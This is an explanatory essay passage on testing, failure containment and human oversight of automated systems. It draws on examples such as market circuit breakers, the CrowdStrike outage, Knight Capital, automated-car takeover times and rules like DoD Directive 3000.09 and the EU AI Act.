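A train with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, trying them all would take about two years. Testers need far fewer tests if a fault depends on only two of the settings. There are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of settings, and each pair can take four combinations of values, for 760 in total. One test covers 190 of these, and eight well-chosen tests can cover them all.

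These eight tests may miss a fault that depends on more settings. The Mars Polar Lander fault needed at least four things together. Twenty settings have 77,520 combinations of four values, and eight tests chosen at random would include any particular one only about 40% of the time. Testing combinations of settings also leaves out timing. The fault with the latecomer, for example, appears only if someone presses the button during the right second.

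Testers can instead run the system for a long time and count failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, this chance must be no more than 5%, so the test has to last

*T* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would need 342 years. If 100 trains ran for one year without a failure, engineers could claim only that the rate was below about one in 290,000 hours.

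Even this assumes that the test conditions match those in service. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the hours logged before it came from a different program. For very low failure rates, engineers must therefore rely mostly on analysis and a simple design, unless they can make rare events happen more often.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can find dangerous interactions in advance by deliberately causing faults, such as cutting the power to a computer, delaying a message or sending a false sensor reading. This tests error-handling code, which ordinary tests rarely reach. On the invented train, a tester could reopen a door just after the power goes on.

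Suppose a certain sensor fault occurs once in 10,000 hours. Engineers inject it 1,000 times, and the train stays safe each time. By the same reasoning as before, they can be 95% confident that the fault leads to an accident in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. Accidents from this fault should then occur less than

0.003 × 1/10,000 = 3 in 10 million hours.

Showing this by waiting for the fault to occur naturally would take about 10 million hours. Injecting faults is faster, but it works only if the injected faults resemble real ones and the figure of one in 10,000 hours is correct. It also gives no information about other faults.

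Finding dangerous interactions also depends on simulating the right fault. Mars Polar Lander's testers simulated a touchdown sensor that was permanently stuck on, but the dangerous fault was a signal that came on only briefly.

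## What limits the harm when an interaction fails?

Hazard analysis and testing will miss some dangerous interactions, so designers also need to limit the damage these cause. They can make a failing system do less harm per minute, or they can stop it sooner. Most ways of doing this add something to the system that can itself interact badly with the rest.

### Automatic limits

A rate limit restricts how often something may happen. The database in the earlier example could serve 300 requests a second, but it was safe from a lasting overload only below 150, because clients might send every request twice. Suppose the clients' software now limits retries to 10% of new requests. Retries can then multiply the load by at most 1.1, and the safe threshold rises to

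300 / 1.1 ≈ 273 requests a second.

The limit on retries also blocks useful retries when nothing is overloaded. If a brief network fault loses 20% of requests, clients can retry only half of the lost requests, although retrying the rest would probably have worked too.

Engineers can also cap how much capacity automation may remove, as AWS planned to do for its load balancers after the October 2025 outage. Suppose a program checks ten servers and may take no more than two out of service. If the check wrongly marks all ten as broken, eight stay in service. But if five servers really break, the program removes two and leaves three broken servers among the eight that still receive traffic, so about 38% of requests fail until a person steps in. The cap is worth having if a faulty check is more likely than a real fault in many servers at once.

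The longest public record of circuit breakers, which halt or slow activity when it passes a limit, comes from stock markets. In the flash crash of 2010, prices recovered just after a five-second pause in one futures market. US regulators later introduced halts for individual shares. According to Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, computers set a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, 5% either way for large companies during most of the day. If the best offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or the best bid stays at the top, trading in that share stops everywhere for at least five minutes.

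Because of the 15-second wait, trading usually continues after a price reaches a band. In 2025, prices reached a band 97,195 times, but only 10,763 of these events led to a halt, according to the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The committee saw no need to change the bands, though its members represent the exchanges and the industry regulator that run the mechanism.

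### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply after a sell-off in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that trading halted 1,278 times that day, and that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

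Such a fund normally costs about as much as the shares it holds. If it becomes cheaper, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. They need to know the shares' prices and be able to trade them, and that morning they often couldn't. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35, five minutes after the official opening, it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists.

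Some funds traded far below their value. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* quotes an analyst's example of a fund that traded below $50 although its shares were never worth less than $71. Exchanges halted it ten times, and for almost an hour it traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds. Each halt protected investors from selling at a bad price, but it also kept out buyers who could have corrected that price. Halting a fund also stopped trading in its options. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained that exchanges had no common procedure for reopening after a halt.

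The slow openings, themselves a precaution, also kept another safeguard from working. A market-wide circuit breaker stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. But the official index uses prices from each share's home exchange, and it used Friday's closing price for shares that had not yet opened there. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the index therefore fell only 5.2%, too little to trigger the breaker, while the largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%.

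It is harder to show that trading halts themselves spread trouble. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. One fund was halted twice, and in the time between the halts, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times the average. For the other two funds, the gap was about six times the usual size. The first halt may have widened the gap by driving traders away, but whatever caused that halt could also have widened it.

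Ordinary selling explains many of the halts. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all of those shares opened on time. The clearest interaction failure that morning was the market-wide breaker's reliance on Friday's prices, though nobody can say whether a 15-minute halt would have helped.

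### Do halts calm markets?

A trading halt can also do harm before it begins. Someone who has to sell today and expects trading to stop at a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%. If many people do this, they push the price towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility and trading rise steeply as a market-wide halt approaches, and finds support for it in market data.

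The best-known example is the market-wide circuit breaker that China's regulators introduced in January 2016 and withdrew after it had triggered on two of its first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that it failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. It may also have interacted with an older safeguard, the daily limit on each share's price. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of a share's upper limit on its price grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold. That result comes from one of several measures and a small group of shares.

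Other studies found no rush to trade before a limit or halt. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that, from 2000 to 2011, traders became more cautious near a share's daily price limit, especially when prices were falling. Global Trading reports that research by the World Federation of Exchanges found similar caution before market-wide halts. The federation's members operate such halts, so they have an interest in the result.

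The spacing of the thresholds may explain some of the disagreement. In China, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended the day, so when trading resumed, the market was only two percentage points from closing for the day. Something similar happened in the United States in October 1997, when the first halt came after a 4.5% fall and prices fell to the second threshold, at about 7%, after trading resumed (Federal Register, 2022). The US thresholds are now 7%, 13% and 20%. Two episodes are not much evidence, but wide spacing gives sellers less reason to hurry after the first halt.

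Research on what happens after a halt is just as divided. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders find a price during the break but made prices more volatile afterwards. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found lower volatility after halts on European exchanges, but also a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

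Trading halts in Tokyo reduced later volatility. Simply comparing trading before and after a halt is misleading, because halts happen at the most volatile moments and volatility would usually have fallen anyway. Tokyo's thresholds for a halt are fixed amounts in yen, which equal different percentages for different shares. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the halt from the turmoil that triggered it.

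The US market-wide circuit breaker triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities as intended, though exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts. The exchanges said the halts had calmed the market. The SEC considered the evidence inconclusive, partly because three of the four halts came around the opening, when volatility normally declines by itself, but it saw no sign of harm. Circuit breakers reliably provide a pause, but whether people use it to calm down seems to depend on the design and the market.

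### Looser coupling

Circuit breakers act once something is going wrong. Designers can also loosen the connections between parts beforehand, so that a failure reaches fewer of them or spreads more slowly.

Releasing changes in stages can limit the harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The update relied on 21 input values, but the program already on the computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the crashes. If it had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

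Staged release creates its own risk because old and new versions run side by side. Knight Capital's loss began with new software on seven servers and old software on the eighth. The versions therefore have to be compatible, and someone has to check that the release finishes. Staging also delays urgent security fixes, and it won't expose a fault that stays dormant, as the one in Knight's Power Peg code did for years.

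Another way is to divide a service into cells that share as little as possible. Suppose one customer's request crashes any server that processes it, as a single flight plan did in Britain in 2023. If eight servers share all the work, retries of that request can crash all eight. With four separate cells of two servers, only a quarter of customers lose service. Engineers can do better by giving customers different pairs of servers. Eight servers form

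8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs,

so if customers are spread evenly, only about 4% have the same pair as the troublesome customer and lose both servers. Many others lose one but can use their other one, provided it can carry the extra load. The cost is more spare capacity, since cells can't lend it to one another. The system that assigns customers to servers is also still shared, and if it fails, the cells don't help.

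Buffers and different designs also loosen coupling, but both can backfire. In the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, a longer queue made recovery harder. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, two independent safeguards gave opposite instructions.

All of these measures take time or money every day. A company that waits a day between stages may lose customers to one that doesn't. US share trading avoids this problem by applying a halt to every exchange and to trading outside the exchanges, so none of them loses business by stopping. The price bands apply only from 9:30 AM to 4:00 PM, but the LULD Plan Operating Committee is working on bands for overnight trading.

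### Handing control back to people

Scharre argues that to control an autonomous system effectively, an operator must be able to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does something unexpected.

Better displays help operators predict what automation will do. An autopilot could show "descending, will level off at 3,000 feet" instead of only the name of its mode. A pilot who meant to level off at 5,000 feet could then see the mistake before the aircraft passed that height. In tests by Sarter and Woods, pilots managed routine tasks but often could not say what the automation would do next, so showing the next action may help more than a clearer mode label. But each extra message takes attention, and Knight's staff ignored 97 e-mails about the fault that nearly ruined the company.

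Correction takes time, and experiments with automated cars have measured how much. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took over in just under three seconds on average. They were quicker in urgent situations and slower if they had been holding a device such as a phone. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over without an emergency, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds, 180 metres in 6.1 seconds and almost 800 metres in 26 seconds.

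Drivers also need time to regain control after they take the wheel. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Designers should therefore plan for slow drivers as well as average ones. Under the United Nations' rules for automated lane-keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts stopping. Stopping protects against a driver who never responds, but a car standing in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it.

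People who rarely take over also need practice. Since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for industrial plants. It makes sense to do this when workload is low, because flying by hand leaves a pilot less attention for everything else.

Operators also need the authority to stop a system before they understand what is wrong with it. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute while its engineers looked for the cause. If losses grew evenly, a rule to disconnect any system still malfunctioning after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million instead of $460 million. Such a rule will sometimes stop a system that is working properly, so it suits trading software better than an aircraft's controls.

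Scharre argues for combining people and machines in teams he calls "centaurs". The machine contributes speed and reliability, and the person contributes the flexibility to handle situations that the machine's designers did not foresee. A person who approves each attack is also a fail-safe, because a faulty weapon can then do only limited damage before somebody notices. Without that person, the weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same fault might do the same.

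UNIDIR doubts that such teams are enough on their own. It cites aerospace research in which more autonomy made the user's job harder by increasing workload and reducing awareness of the machine's actions. The Patriot crews' experience supports this doubt, since they had the formal power to stop an engagement but little time, training or reliable information to use it well. Scharre's argument is strongest where the machine can wait for a person's answer. In a missile defence that has to fire within seconds, the person contributes mainly by deciding beforehand when and where to switch on the automatic mode.

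### Rules on human oversight

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off. The directive exempts some supervised defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, the kind Patriot's automatic mode was meant to counter. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, the department can change it. A senior official can also waive the reviews in an emergency.

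Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers civilian systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

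The monitoring experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias and a second reviewer both protect only weakly. The requirement to provide a safe way to stop is more useful because engineers can test whether the stopping mechanism works.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described a further risk in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

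The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, but she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. The recommended reprimand for the Patriot tactical director is a clearer case, because the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

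Elish's argument rests on a few selected cases, so it doesn't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. But it exposes a weakness in oversight rules. A company can satisfy a loosely worded rule by assigning someone to watch a screen, even if that person has two seconds to act and no way of knowing anything is wrong. Regulators could instead ask companies to test ordinary operators with unannounced faults and report how many the operators stop in time.
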